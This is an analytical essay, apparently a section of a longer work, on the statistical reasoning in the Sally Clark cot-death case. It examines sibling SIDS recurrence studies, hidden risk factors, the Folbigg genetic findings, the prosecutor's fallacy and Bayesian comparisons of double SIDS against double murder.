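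An invented example shows how much an unknown factor could matter. Suppose that 1 per cent of the families with none of the three risk factors have a hidden factor that makes cot death 50 times as likely as in the rest. For the average to stay at 1 in 8,543, the risk must be about 1 in 255 for a baby in the affected families and 1 in 12,700 for a baby in the others.

Among 100 million of these supposedly low-risk families, the million with the hidden factor would suffer about 3,900 first deaths, and the other 99 million would suffer about 7,800. So after one death, the chance that a family has the hidden factor rises from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3. Of the 3,900 bereaved families with the hidden factor, about 15 would lose their next baby too, compared with fewer than one of the 7,800 without it. That makes about 16 double deaths in 100 million families, or roughly 1 in 6 million. The recurrence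 ratio is nearly 12.

Other invented factors give very different answers.

| Low-risk families with the hidden factor | Their risk compared with the rest | Recurrence ratio | Chance of two deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 1 in 73 million |
| 1 in 100 | 10 times | 1.7 | 1 in 44 million |
| 1 in 100 | 50 times | 12 | 1 in 6 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 times | 112 | 1 in 650,000 |

The rate for a single death is 1 in 8,543 in every row. Even if the CESDI researchers had measured that average perfectly, without the sampling error that Dawid worried about, they would not have known which row was closest to the truth.

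The hidden factor in the third row could be something ordinary, since a risk of 1 in 255 is lower than the 1 in 214 for families with all three known factors. The factor in the last row is more like a rare inherited disorder that kills about 1 in 26 babies in the families that carry it. If a pathologist detected the disorder, the death would no longer count as SIDS, but deaths from disorders that nobody could detect would stay in the figures.

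After allowing for all the uncertainties together, Dawid thought it would be hard to rule out a probability of 1 in a million or even much higher. A rare but powerful hidden factor could raise the figure that far even if the original rate were correct. This does not show that such a factor exists, and a ratio of 112 would need a good deal of evidence.

### Independence as a default

In his statement for the first appeal, Dawid called independence "a very extreme and a priori unreasonable position" that needed justification like any other. He rejected in advance the possible defence that Meadow had no information about a link between the deaths and so took the neutral course by assuming there was none.

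The formula for the recurrence ratio supports him. Unless something else offsets the differences between families, a ratio of exactly 1 means that all low-risk families have the same risk, whatever their genes and however they live. That is a strong claim about a condition whose causes are unknown.

Ignorance doesn't lead to independence in simpler cases either. If you find a bent coin and consider every possible bias equally plausible, the chance of heads on the first toss is 1/2. Because you don't know the bias, a first head is evidence that the coin favours heads, which makes a second head more likely. The chance of two heads is therefore 1/3, not 1/4.

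The philosopher Sesardic (2007) offers a better defence in *Sudden Infant Death or Murder*. He points out that whether cot deaths in a family are independent is a question for paediatricians, which statisticians cannot settle by pure reasoning. If Meadow had medical grounds for believing the deaths were independent, his multiplication was valid, and he was at worst mistaken about a fact. Sesardic quotes a 1997 publication in which Meadow wrote that SIDS did not seem to involve specific genetic factors, so there was "no reason to expect recurrence within a family". Several other specialists also thought that later siblings faced no greater risk than other babies.

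This is a good answer to the charge that Meadow forgot a rule of probability. It also shows that the Oxford statistician Peter Donnelly overstated the problem when he said in a radio documentary that, unless someone had established independence, the calculation was "just wrong", since an assumption that nobody has established can still be true.

But Meadow's published reason is weak. It deals only with genes, though brothers also share a home, and the table he showed the jury was evidence that household circumstances matter. Failing to find a specific genetic factor is also poor evidence that none exists, because SIDS is by definition a death that doctors cannot explain. Sesardic himself stresses this feature of the diagnosis when he argues that some deaths recorded as SIDS are really homicides.

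Sesardic adds that Meadow was under no immediate obligation to justify his opinion, because nobody asked him to and the defence did not challenge it when he gave it. Professor Berry challenged the squaring later in the trial. In any case, the jury needed to know that the figure depended on a disputed medical opinion. Meadow could have told them that 1 in 73 million was right only if the boys shared no further risk, and that he believed they shared none.

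### When the first death changes the second

Sesardic also argues that there are equally strong reasons to expect a second death to be less likely. Parents who have lost a baby will probably take extreme care with the next one. They may stop smoking, follow medical advice strictly and hardly ever leave the baby alone. He concludes that no one can know in advance whether the effect of this care is weaker or stronger than the effect of shared risks.

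A common cause makes a first death informative about the family's risk without changing it. But a first death can also directly change the second baby's risk by changing what the parents do. Extra care lowers the risk, but it could also rise, for example if a grieving parent started smoking again.

If bereavement multiplies every family's risk by some number c, the formula becomes:

recurrence ratio = c × (1 + variance / m²)

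If extra care halves the risk, the ratio for the CESDI mix of families drops from 2.1 to just over 1, and the deaths look almost independent. Squaring would then give nearly the right answer for the population, but only because two large effects happened to cancel. With the invented hidden factor, halving the risk would lower the ratio from nearly 12 to about 6. Parents would have to remove more than nine-tenths of the risk to bring that ratio down to 1.

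So Sesardic is right that logic alone does not settle the direction of the error, but extra care has to be very effective to offset a strong hidden factor. Some evidence also suggests that bereaved parents do not always change their habits. *Examining recurrent SUDI in families*, in Contemporary Pediatrics, describes a study of sibling deaths among families in the CONI programme. Many parents had continued to smoke or to share a bed with the baby in hazardous conditions, and the researchers found that these habits caused or contributed to six of the deaths. But the study covered only families in which another baby had died, so it would have missed parents whose precautions worked.

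The Clarks could do less than most parents to reduce the known risks, since they did not smoke and already had a comfortable income. They did have help from CONI, and Dawid notes that Harry was under intensive medical monitoring because of his brother's death. The monitoring may have lowered Harry's risk, but it could still have been well above 1 in 8,543 if the brothers shared a danger that neither their parents nor their doctors knew about.

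## How often a second cot death follows a first

If cot deaths in a family were independent, babies born after a cot death would die of SIDS no more often than other babies. Researchers can test this by following the siblings of babies who died, but even very large studies contain few second deaths. At the CESDI study's overall rate of 1 in 1,300, researchers would expect one death by chance among 1,300 such children, and only two if the risk were doubled.

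### Estimates published before the trial

At least five teams had published recurrence ratios by 1999. The figures below come from Sesardic and from *Recurrence* (2019), a survey by lawyers assisting an Australian inquiry into the convictions of Kathleen Folbigg, whose four young children had all died.

| Study | SIDS deaths per 1,000 siblings | Recurrence ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Irgens and colleagues, 1984 (Norway) | 5.6 for the next baby, 4.8 for subsequent siblings | 3.7 |
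| Peterson and colleagues, 1986 (Washington State) | – | 1.9 |
| Beal and Blundell, 1988 | 21.2, or at least 11 | 10.1, or at least 5.2 |
| Guntheroth and colleagues, 1990 | 13 | 4.8 |
| Øyen and colleagues, 1996 (Norway) | – | Nearly 6 |

All the ratios are above 1, but some are based on only a few deaths. Guntheroth's team found five deaths among 385 siblings, and two fewer would have cut the ratio from 4.8 to about 2.9. The second Norwegian study had a low autopsy rate.

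Beal and Blundell thought a small group of families accounted for much of the high average risk they found. They put the risk of another SIDS death at less than twice the expected rate for 92 per cent of families who had lost a baby, while the other 8 per cent had a significantly increased risk. A strong hidden factor in a few families would produce this pattern.

In Britain, the CONI programme reported in 1998 on 5,000 babies born to bereaved parents. It finally classed eight of the babies' deaths as true cot deaths, a rate of 1.6 per 1,000, about twice the CESDI rate for all families.

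### The dispute over the CONI deaths

In 2005, two years after Clark's release, The Lancet published what was then the largest follow-up of bereaved families. Robert Carpenter and his colleagues studied 6,373 babies who had completed the CONI programme by the end of 1999. Newswise's *Repeated unexpected infant deaths most likely to be from natural causes*, a press release about the paper, reports that 57 babies died, 48 of them unexpectedly, and that two families lost two babies while in the programme. That left 46 first deaths to classify.

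After enquiries that included family interviews and autopsy reviews, Carpenter's team judged 40 of the 46 deaths (87 per cent) natural and the other six probable homicides. Eighteen families had suffered two SIDS deaths. The researchers put the recurrence ratio at 5.71 or more, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.10 to 7.74. The 18 second SIDS deaths alone give a rate of 2.8 per 1,000, 3.7 times the CESDI rate.

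Other paediatricians objected to how the team had classified the deaths. Carpenter used "unnatural" to mean that a parent had killed the child, and counted all other deaths as natural. The journalist Jonathan Gornall argued in the BMJ in 2006 that this rule was right for a court but not for research, where a death can be undetermined. He also claimed that the team had reclassified deaths that John Emery, a co-author who had since died, had considered unnatural or indeterminate.

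The researchers denied this. In their reply, *Special report adds nothing new, say paper authors*, they pointed out that a risk factor cannot even suggest homicide unless you know how common it is in all the relevant groups. This is a fair point about likelihood ratios, because a chaotic household may be common among parents who kill a baby but is also common among parents whose babies die of SIDS.

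Christopher Bacon and Edmund Hey reviewed the same deaths in 2007 and classed 43 per cent as probably natural, 43 per cent as undetermined and 13 per cent as probably unnatural. Those percentages match 20, 20 and 6 of the 46 deaths. They seem to have kept the same number of homicides and moved half of Carpenter's natural deaths to a new category, "undetermined". Counting none of the 20 undetermined deaths as natural would lower the recurrence ratio to nearly 3.

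### Why older studies may run high

In *How common is repeat sudden infant death syndrome?*, Bacon, Hall and colleagues (2008) reviewed eight earlier studies with ratios between 1.7 and 10.1 and concluded that all of them had serious flaws, most of which would push the ratio up.

Patient Care Online's *SIDS Recurrence Overestimated, Researchers Say* lists problems with the studies of recurrence. Some missed cases or found them in a biased way. Only one tested even partly for inherited diseases that can look like SIDS, and doctors did not recognise the best known of these, a disorder of fat metabolism, until 1984. Only one made a partial attempt to rule out hidden homicide. None compared bereaved families with other families at similar risk, so the studies could not separate the effect of a previous death from the effects of smoking and poverty.

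The reviewers still thought a family's risk after one SIDS death was probably higher than the ordinary risk for similar families. They said that nobody could quantify the increase, but that it was almost certainly smaller than most of the studies suggested.

Some of these flaws matter more than others in a murder trial. A homicide recorded as SIDS inflates the apparent rate of repeat natural deaths, and Bacon was right to worry about that. But a baby who dies of an undetected inherited disease has died naturally. Removing that death improves the estimate of how often "true" SIDS recurs but worsens the estimate of how often innocent parents lose two babies.

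The comparison with similar families matters because Meadow's rate of 1 in 8,543 already accounted for smoking, income and the mother's age. Campbell and colleagues, who included several of the same reviewers, estimated that those known factors alone would lead to 14 second SIDS deaths among Carpenter's 6,373 babies, with an interval from 7 to 21. Carpenter's team had found 18, so the known factors looked almost sufficient to explain the second deaths.

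The researchers did not know how many CONI families smoked or had no wage income, so they used their high-risk scenario, in which the odds of each factor are twice those in the CESDI data. This makes the result less reassuring than it looks. With the actual CESDI mix of these factors, they predicted 5 deaths, with an interval from 2 to 11.

The expected figure of 5 deaths is itself odd, because their own model gives a risk of 1.47 per 1,000 after a first death, which would mean about 9 deaths among 6,373 babies. You get 5 by using the rate for all families, which ignores the first death. Even with 9 expected, the chance of seeing 18 or more is less than 1 in 100.

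So the known factors can explain the CONI deaths only if the programme drew its families from a considerably more disadvantaged population than the CESDI study did. That is possible, since joining was voluntary. Some of the babies may also have been born before the "Back to Sleep" campaign, when everyone's risk was higher. Otherwise, about half of the second deaths need another explanation.

### Newer figures

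Garstang, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *Recurrent sudden unexpected death in infancy*, followed the next cohort of CONI families, with 6,608 babies born between 2000 and 2015. Some parents in these families had gone on smoking or sharing a bed with the baby in hazardous conditions. Twenty-six families lost a second baby unexpectedly, and three of those lost a third. The rate of second deaths was 3.93 per 1,000 (confidence interval 2.7 to 5.8), which the researchers described as ten times the national rate.

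But their national rate covered only unexplained deaths, while the 3.93 figure covered all unexpected deaths. Of the 29 deaths in the programme, the researchers attributed six to accidental asphyxia, four to medical causes and four to homicide or probable homicide. They put the rate for the remaining 15, which were unexplained, at 2.27 per 1,000, about five times the national rate for 2006 and seven times the rate for 2016. Even the lower end of its interval, 1.4 per 1,000, is more than three times the 2006 rate.

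The three families that each lost three babies differed in ways a single ratio doesn't show. In one, the researchers thought all three deaths were probably homicides by the same parent. In another, all three were classed as unascertained because there was too little information. The third family's babies were all classed as SIDS, but they had similar malformations of the hippocampus, a part of the brain, which might point to a genetic syndrome.

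The CONI data have no control group and omit bereaved parents who avoided the programme. Glinge, Rossetti and colleagues (2023) avoided both problems in *Risk of Sudden Infant Death Syndrome Among Siblings of Children Who Died* by using Danish national registers. They studied all 2,666,834 babies in Denmark between 1978 and 2016 and found 1,540 SIDS deaths. They had family records for 1,465 of the babies who died, and these babies had 2,384 siblings at risk.

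Eight of the siblings also died of SIDS. If deaths within a family were independent, you would expect about two, and the chance of eight or more would be below 1 in 1,000. The recurrence ratio was 4.27 (interval 2.13 to 8.53) after adjusting for sex, age and calendar year, and 3.50 (1.75 to 7.01) after also adjusting for the mother's age and education.

| Group | Siblings | Second deaths | Ratio | Ratio after adjusting for mother's age and education |
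|---|---|---|---|---|
| All siblings | 2,384 | 8 | 4.27 | 3.50 |
| Siblings born after 1992 | 1,286 | 4 | 9.10 | 7.27 |

The ratio was higher for later births because cot death had become much rarer in the general population, where parents had stopped putting babies to sleep on their fronts, while the siblings' risk had hardly moved. About 3.1 per 1,000 siblings born after 1992 died of SIDS, against 3.6 per 1,000 of those born earlier. You would expect this if the campaigns against front sleeping removed a danger that most babies shared and left those that run in particular families. But only four siblings died of SIDS in each period, and the interval for the later ratio runs from 3.42 to 24.25.

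The registers had no information on smoking or sleeping position, and half of the siblings lived in low-income households, compared with a third of other babies. Education is a rough substitute for these factors. The diagnoses were also imperfect. When the same group checked autopsy reports for an earlier study, the diagnosis was correct for 81 of 98 deaths registered as SIDS. One or two of the eight deaths could also have been hidden homicides, which would matter with numbers this small.

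Even so, this is better evidence than anything available in 1999, because it covers a whole country and doesn't depend on which parents volunteered. With the later CONI figures, it makes a ratio of exactly 1 very hard to believe for the population as a whole. About 4 is a reasonable estimate, though 2 and 8 are both possible.

### What brothers and sisters share

Some of the shared risk comes from the parents' circumstances. *Primary prevention for offspring of parents with mental illness* describes a Swedish study by Webb and colleagues of nearly 2.5 million births. The odds of SIDS were about three times as high if the mother had ever been admitted for psychiatric treatment, and nearly seven times as high if both parents had. If the mother had been admitted because of alcohol or drugs, the odds were 6.5 times as high. A parent's long-term illness or addiction is likely to affect more than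 one child, whatever the mechanism.

These dangers have become more concentrated as cot death has become rarer. *Changes in background characteristics and risk factors among SIDS infants in England* compared deaths in 2020 with earlier ones and found that the babies who died in 2020 were more vulnerable. This weakens the Danish researchers' argument that, because SIDS still clustered in families after 1992, environmental factors alone were unlikely to be the main cause. The campaigns mostly changed how babies slept, and smoking and poverty continued to run in families.

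The evidence for genetic causes is more direct, though patchy. Glinge and colleagues cite a study that sequenced genes from 161 babies who had died of SIDS and found variants that may have caused the death in 20 per cent of them. Other data suggest that 5 to 15 per cent of SIDS deaths result from variants affecting the heart's ion channels, which control its electrical rhythm. These conditions can kill a baby without leaving any signs that a pathologist could see.

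On the other hand, a search through the protein-coding genes of 427 babies, not limited to genes already suspected, produced no statistically significant result. The Danish team took this to mean that many different genes are involved, each in very few families. They may be right, but the result would also be unsurprising if genes mattered less than they think.

A genetic cause doesn't always raise the risk for the next baby. Some variants are new mutations that neither parent carries, and these are unlikely to recur. If a parent carries a dominant variant, one copy of which is enough to cause harm, each child has a 1 in 2 chance of inheriting it. A recessive disorder requires a copy from each parent, so if both are carriers, each child has a 1 in 4 chance of inheriting the disorder.

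A modest amount of inherited disease could produce the whole Danish result. Suppose that 10 per cent of first SIDS deaths came from dominant variants, that the next sibling had a 1 in 2 chance of inheriting the same variant, and that 1 in 20 babies with such a variant died. The average risk added to the next sibling would be 1/10 × 1/2 × 1/20, or 2.5 per 1,000, close to the excess of about 2.6 per 1,000 among the Danish siblings. The 1 in 20 is invented, so this shows only that genes could explain the excess.

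### Kathleen Folbigg

Folbigg's four children died in New South Wales between 1989 and 1999. Caleb was 19 days old, Patrick 8 months, Sarah 10 months and Laura 18 months. In 2003 a jury convicted Folbigg of murdering Patrick, Sarah and Laura and of the manslaughter of Caleb. The prosecution had no clear physical evidence of smothering and relied heavily on her diaries and on how unlikely it seemed that four children in one family would die naturally.

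At Kathleen Folbigg's trial, prosecutors asked medical experts whether they knew of any family in which three or more children had died suddenly from unexplained natural causes, but nobody gave the jury a figure like 1 in 73 million. Professors Herdson, Berry and Byard and Dr Beal all said they knew of no such family, according to the Folbigg Inquiry. Berry and Byard had helped Clark's defence. Dr Cooper told the court that an inherited link in SIDS was extremely improbable and that the risk of a recurrence was probably no higher than in the general population.

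In 1986 one doctor described the cot deaths of five consecutive siblings, and a paper the following year included two families with four SIDS deaths and two with three. The 1998 CONI report included another family with three. Berry thought the older reports did not withstand scrutiny, and he had a point, since some of the early cases might well have been homicides. He also warned that not knowing of any cases did not mean there were none.

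In cross-examination, Byard could not rule out a single natural cause for all four Folbigg deaths, but he agreed that this would be an unreasonable conclusion. He had also never come across four siblings who died of four different natural causes. A jury could easily have forgotten the possibilities between these extremes, such as two of the children sharing a cause while the others died of something else.

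In 2018 and 2019 geneticists found that Folbigg and both of her daughters carried a rare variant of CALM2. The gene helps to make calmodulin, a protein that regulates the heartbeat, and other calmodulin variants can kill children suddenly. Her two sons did not carry the CALM2 variant. Experts at the 2019 inquiry disagreed about whether it was dangerous. Reginald Blanch, the retired judge who led the inquiry, preferred the view of those who were more sceptical of the danger and found no reasonable doubt about Folbigg's guilt.

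Further laboratory work indicated that the variant disrupted the protein much as known lethal variants do. A second inquiry, led by the former chief justice Tom Bathurst, heard this evidence. He concluded that the variant might have caused the girls' deaths, that an underlying neurological disorder might have caused Patrick's, and that the prosecution's case over Caleb's death was much weaker without the other three. The state's governor pardoned Folbigg in June 2023, after she had spent 20 years in prison, and the Court of Criminal Appeal quashed her convictions that December.

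The variant is extremely rare, so squaring its frequency in the population would make it look almost impossible for two children to have it. But if their mother carries it, the chance that two particular children both inherit it is 1 in 4. Nobody has proved that the variant killed Sarah or Laura, and it does not always kill, since Folbigg herself was a healthy adult with it. The courts had to decide only whether there was a reasonable possibility that it killed them.

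The effect on Caleb's case resembles that in Clark's second appeal, where a possible infection in Harry also made the conviction over Christopher's death unsafe. When a jury treats each death as evidence about the others, a natural explanation for one weakens the inference that the others were killings. Folbigg's case shows that a possible genetic cause can go unnoticed through four post-mortems and a trial, but it is not evidence that Clark's sons had an inherited disease, and no similar genetic finding played a part in Clark's appeal.

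### Was Meadow's assumption reasonable in 1999?

Sesardic's defence of Meadow relies on many specialists who believed that SIDS did not recur more often than chance would predict. Peterson's team had told parents that their risk was "virtually the same" as that of families of similar size with mothers of similar age. In 1988 Irgens and Peterson reported no significant increase among Norwegian siblings. An editor of a leading paediatrics journal wrote in 1997 that SIDS does not run in families but murder does. The American Academy of Pediatrics considered an increased risk unlikely in 2001, and according to a major forensic pathology textbook, siblings had the same risk as everyone else.

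Some respected specialists therefore agreed with Meadow, and squaring the rate was not necessarily a beginner's mistake. Cooper's evidence at Folbigg's trial supports this. He said that the literature of ten years earlier would have described the risk of a second death as very much increased, but that by 2003 specialists were debating whether it was a little higher or no higher.

However, the measurements supported independence much less than the opinions did. Peterson's own ratio was 1.9, and the others published before the trial were higher. In 1980, *Sudden Infant Death Syndrome*, a paper on the breathing of bereaved parents' later babies, treated it as known that these babies had four to six times the normal risk. Some of the reassuring statements were also conditional. The pathologist Bruce Beckwith limited his to families with no relevant history and no excess of risk factors, and to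 deaths whose post-mortem findings were "classic for SIDS", which hardly anyone thought Christopher's were.

A finding of "no significant increase" is weak evidence of independence when second deaths are this rare. In a study as large as the Danish one, about two second deaths would be expected if the deaths were independent, and about six would be needed to reject independence at the usual significance level. If the siblings' true risk were double the ordinary one, a study of that size would still miss the increase about four times out of five. Researchers who found no significant increase in smaller groups therefore had no sound basis for telling a jury that the ratio was 1.

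Newer evidence goes against the independence hypothesis, at least for families in general, but parents can take some comfort from the low absolute risk. HealthDay (2023) reported an American Academy of Pediatrics expert's view that the overall risk to a later sibling remained under 1 per cent. A later sibling can have four times the usual risk and still have a risk well below 1 per cent, and some of the older reassurances may have been about this absolute risk.

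Sesardic anticipated that the independence assumption might prove false. After lowering the published ratios to allow for hidden homicides, he argued that the true ratio was very unlikely to exceed 4. His upper limit is now close to the best estimate. He multiplied Meadow's rate by 4 for the second baby and got a probability of about 1 in 18 million for two SIDS deaths in a family like the Clarks. Because that probability is still tiny, he doubted that the squaring had misled the jury nearly as badly as the Royal Statistical Society implied.

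### From the population to the Clarks

The mathematician Ray Hill proposed a larger correction in 2004, estimating that a second sibling's risk was 5 to 10 times the ordinary risk. That would change 1 in 73 million to between 1 in 15 million and 1 in 7 million. But he and Sesardic both used ratios for families in general, and nobody knows whether these apply to families with none of the three CESDI risk factors.

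They may be too high, because Meadow's rate already took into account the three recorded factors, which by themselves give a ratio of 2.1 in Campbell and colleagues' model. If hidden factors make double deaths more common by the same multiple in every group of families, the overall ratio is 2.1 times that multiple. An overall ratio of 4.27 then leaves a multiple of about 2 for the hidden factors, which gives a probability of 1 in 36 million for the Clarks. The ends of the Danish interval give 1 in 73 million and 1 in 18 million.

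This calculation is rough because it combines Danish deaths with English risk factors. It also assumes that the hidden factors affect risk in proportion to the known ones, which a genetic disorder might not do. A fatal heart condition, for example, could kill babies at the same rate in comfortable non-smoking homes as anywhere else.

Suppose that 1 family in 10,000, rich or poor, carries a disorder that gives each baby a 1 in 20 chance of an apparent cot death. The disorder would be hard to notice in the whole population, because it would cause fewer than 1 in 100 cot deaths and raise the model's overall recurrence ratio only from 2.1 to about 2.6. But families with no risk factors have so few other cot deaths that the disorder would account for about 95 per cent of their double deaths. Their recurrence ratio would be about 19, and their chance of two deaths would be about 1 in 3.8 million.

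Campbell and colleagues wrote that their modelling suggested a very low risk of a second SIDS death in families with no risk factors. They assumed that only the three factors connect the deaths, so the model was almost certain to produce this result.

Measuring the ratio directly for families with no risk factors would take a very large study. The CESDI study probably included about 17 SIDS deaths in such families over three years. Even if the true ratio were as high as 19, and each of those families had one more baby, a study of that size would have to run for nearly 80 years to expect one second death.

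## Comparing two rare explanations

*How general is the natural frequency effect?* (2024) points out that correcting the squaring still leaves a tiny number. A juror impressed by 1 in 73 million would probably be impressed by the corrected figure too. But neither figure is the probability that Clark was innocent, and better SIDS data could not turn either into that probability.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

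Meadow's figure was an estimate of how often two babies in such a family would die of SIDS. The jury already knew that two babies had died, and had to decide why. The prosecutor's fallacy is to treat the probability of the evidence if the defendant is innocent as the probability that the defendant is innocent. A juror who made this mistake would think there was only 1 chance in 73 million that Clark had not killed her sons.

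An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) shows how large the error can be. Suppose blood from a crime scene matches the defendant's, and 5 per cent of people with no connection to the crime would also match. Before the test, the other evidence gave a 1 per cent chance that the blood was the defendant's. Among 1,000 defendants in the same position, 10 left the blood and match, and about 50 of the other 990 match by coincidence. The probability that a matching defendant left the blood is therefore about 10 in 60, or 17 per cent, far below the 95 per cent that someone would get by subtracting the 5 per cent from 100.

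*Probability and evidence* (Mortera and Dawid, 2008) uses Clark's trial to illustrate the fallacy. Nobody knows whether any juror reasoned this way, but Dawid thought such an interpretation could have swayed the jury, "if only subconsciously". He also criticised a vaguer version, the assumption that a very rare event did not happen. That reasoning would also rule out the deaths of Christopher and Harry, which did happen, because the chance of losing two babies from any cause is tiny.

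Using a less extreme figure does not help. In January 2000 the epidemiologist Stephen Watkins argued in the BMJ that the court should disregard Christopher's death because it had drawn attention to Clark. That would have left the rate for a single death, about 1 in 8,500. Dawid replied that under this principle nobody could be convicted on the evidence that led to their arrest, and that Harry's death, not Christopher's, had aroused suspicion. A juror who took 1 in 8,500 as the chance that Clark was innocent would also be committing the same fallacy.

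### Two murders are rare too

*Statement of Professor A. P. Dawid*, written evidence for the first appeal, applies Meadow's method to murder. England and Wales had 649,489 live births in 1996, and official statistics later classed 14 of those babies as murdered in their first year, or about 1 in 46,400. Squaring this gives 1 in 2.15 billion for two murders in one family. (The statement misprints the 14 as a 4, but its result is based on 14.) If 1 in 73 million is small enough to rule out two cot deaths, this smaller probability also rules out two murders.

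Dawid called this argument spurious, and squaring a murder rate is at least as dubious as squaring a SIDS rate. But the argument shows that every explanation for the deaths was extremely improbable beforehand, so the jury needed to know how the explanations compared. In his later chapter, Dawid divided one squared figure by the other and got a probability of guilt of only 3.5 per cent, before counting any medical evidence. He did not believe either figure, but used them to show that the 73 million figure, which seemed to prove guilt, could just as easily support innocence.

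He explained the correct method with invented numbers. Suppose that two SIDS deaths happen in 1 in 5 million families like the Clarks, and two murders in 1 in 15 million. Among 150 million such families, 30 would lose two babies to SIDS and 10 would lose two to murder. If those are the only possible causes, a family that has lost two babies is one of these 40, so the probability is 3/4 that the babies died of SIDS and 1/4 that they were murdered.

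Now suppose medical signs like those the doctors reported would appear in 1 in 20 double murders and 1 in 100 double SIDS deaths, a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of murder. Out of 300 families with two SIDS deaths, 3 would show the signs, and so would 5 out of 100 families with two murders. The probability of murder therefore rises from 1/4 to 5/8, which is still far from certainty even though the evidence in the example clearly favours murder. Dawid insisted that these numbers were artificial and not part of his evidence.

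Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so the answer would have been the same if both explanations had been a thousand times rarer. But an error in the SIDS figure changes the ratio. If two SIDS deaths are four times as likely as Meadow said, the odds in favour of SIDS are also four times as high.

### Three ratios

Sesardic accepts this method but rejects the numbers that statisticians put into it. He uses the chain rule to split the comparison into three parts:

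odds of two SIDS deaths against two murders = single-death ratio × repeat ratio × medical ratio

The single-death ratio is the chance that a baby dies of SIDS divided by the chance that a baby is murdered. The repeat ratio is the chance of a second SIDS death after a first, divided by the chance of a second murder after a first. Multiplying these two ratios gives the prior odds. The medical ratio is the probability of the medical evidence given SIDS, divided by its probability given murder.

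Joyce estimated the chance of a second SIDS death at about 1 in 100, using an analysis by Hill that put the recurrence ratio between 10 and 22. The table's figures for Hill combine his later recurrence ratio of 5 to 10 with the SIDS rate for all families and his two murder figures, as Sesardic reports them.

| | Hill | Joyce | Sesardic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SIDS death | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 1,303 | 1 in 1,450 |
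| One murder | 1 in 21,700 | 1 in 21,700 | 1 in 8,100 |
| SIDS after SIDS | 1 in 260 to 1 in 130 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,450, or 4 times that |
| Murder after murder | 1 in 128 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Prior odds | SIDS, by 8 to 1 up to 16 to 1 | SIDS, by 2 to 1 | Murder, by 25 to 1 or 6 to 1 |

All three used rates for the whole population, because nobody had a murder rate for comfortable, non-smoking families. This is fair to Clark only if such families have a similarly reduced risk of both SIDS and murder. Sesardic describes a 2002 calculation in which Dawid compared the low SIDS rate of 1 in 8,543 with a murder rate for all families, a mismatch that worked against Clark. Dawid squared both rates, applied a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of murder, and still found only a 4 per cent probability of guilt.

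Joyce's result is also sensitive to her inputs. She rounded 1 in 130,000 to 1 in 100,000, which gave a probability of just over two-thirds that Clark was innocent. *Simple Bayesian Problems*, a worked example based on her article and Hill's papers, keeps the unrounded figure, which would lower the probability to about 63 per cent. Her figure of 1 in 100 for a second SIDS death is a bigger problem, since it implies a recurrence ratio of 13, and later evidence suggests about 4. With a ratio of 4 and her other numbers unchanged, double murder is about twice as likely as two SIDS deaths.

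### Murders hidden among the cot deaths

Sesardic first corrects for murders that doctors have mistaken for SIDS. A parent who smothers a baby has a strong reason to say it died of SIDS, and a post-mortem cannot distinguish SIDS from suffocation with a soft object. SIDS deaths should be mistaken for murder less often, because a murder conviction requires proof and innocent parents seldom confess.

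Even if only a small share of recorded SIDS deaths were murders, the single-death ratio would change substantially, because recorded SIDS deaths far outnumber recorded murders. The CESDI study counted 363 SIDS deaths. If 10 per cent of them were murders, that would be 36 deaths in the study area, or 49 when scaled up to a year's births in England and Wales. Police were recording about 30 infant killings a year, so the true number would be 79. The SIDS rate would fall by a tenth while the murder rate more than doubled, reducing the single-death ratio from about 16 to 5.6. The ratio would be 8.6 if 5 per cent of SIDS deaths were murders, and 3.1 if 20 per cent were.

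Sesardic also corrects Dawid's murder counts. For 1997 Dawid used seven deaths, the number officially recorded as homicides. Another 17 were recorded as injuries that might have been deliberate, and the Office for National Statistics recommended adding such cases to get a better estimate. Sesardic is right about this, because most of those deaths were later reclassified as homicide.

The share of hidden murders is much less certain. Sesardic took his 10 per cent from *Sudden unexpected death and covert homicide in infancy* (2004), in which Levene and Bacon estimated about 30 to 40 covert infant homicides a year but said it was impossible to be certain. Other estimates he cites run from 10 to 20 per cent, and a 1999 article reported that pathologists privately suspected 20 to 40 per cent. These estimates do not all measure the same thing. The CESDI researchers' figure of 14 per cent, for instance,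 includes deaths in which maltreatment was only a secondary or alternative explanation.

Joyce thought that disagreeing with her analysis meant assuming that hundreds or thousands of mothers murder their children undetected every year. That is true if the statistics are supposed to prove guilt. With her other numbers, a 95 per cent probability of murder would require over 1,200 infant murders a year, more than twice the number of SIDS deaths. But only about 35 undetected murders a year would make the two explanations equally likely, and that is in the middle of Levene and Bacon's range. At that number, there is still reasonable doubt, as she concluded, but the statistics no longer favour innocence.

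### Murder after murder

Dawid squared the murder rate to show what was wrong with squaring the SIDS rate. Sesardic objects that squaring is a far bigger error for murder than for SIDS. If the first death was a murder that doctors recorded as natural, the killer is still free and will look after the next baby. Child abuse tends to be repeated, and people who have killed are more likely than others to kill. He asks which of two people you would choose as a babysitter if you knew only that one had killed her own child.

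He is right that the murders would not be independent. The parent is a common cause, as the trick die was for the two sixes, and this could greatly raise the probability of a second murder. Even Hill's figure of 1 in 128 is about 170 times the ordinary risk of murder. Repeat murders do happen. In 1972 the American doctor Alfred Steinschneider described two siblings whose deaths he attributed to a breathing disorder, and other doctors read his paper as strong evidence that SIDS runs in families. Their mother, Waneta Hoyt, had already lost three other children. She later confessed to killing all five, withdrew the confession, and was convicted in 1995. But we cannot estimate from one case how often an undetected killer kills again.

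Sesardic gives four reasons for rejecting Hill's 1 in 128. Hill used data from a programme that parents joined voluntarily. He did not allow for murders recorded as SIDS. He accepted every recorded double SIDS as genuine. Finally, Sesardic finds it hard to believe that a baby living with a parent who has already killed one child faces a risk below 1 per cent. He uses Joyce's 1 in 10 instead.

But Joyce chose 1 in 10 to show that the calculation favoured Clark even with a generous allowance for murder. She wrote that the figure almost certainly overestimated how often double murders happen. Sesardic uses it as a central estimate, which makes his result look much firmer than it is.

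Sesardic's main prior of 25 to 1 for murder also wrongly assumes that SIDS deaths within a family are independent. That assumption might be defensible for families with none of the known risk factors, but he had switched to the rate for all families, and in that mixed population the three CESDI factors alone roughly double the chance of a second death. His alternative assumption, that a first SIDS death makes a second four times as likely, is more realistic and reduces the odds for murder to about 6 to 1.

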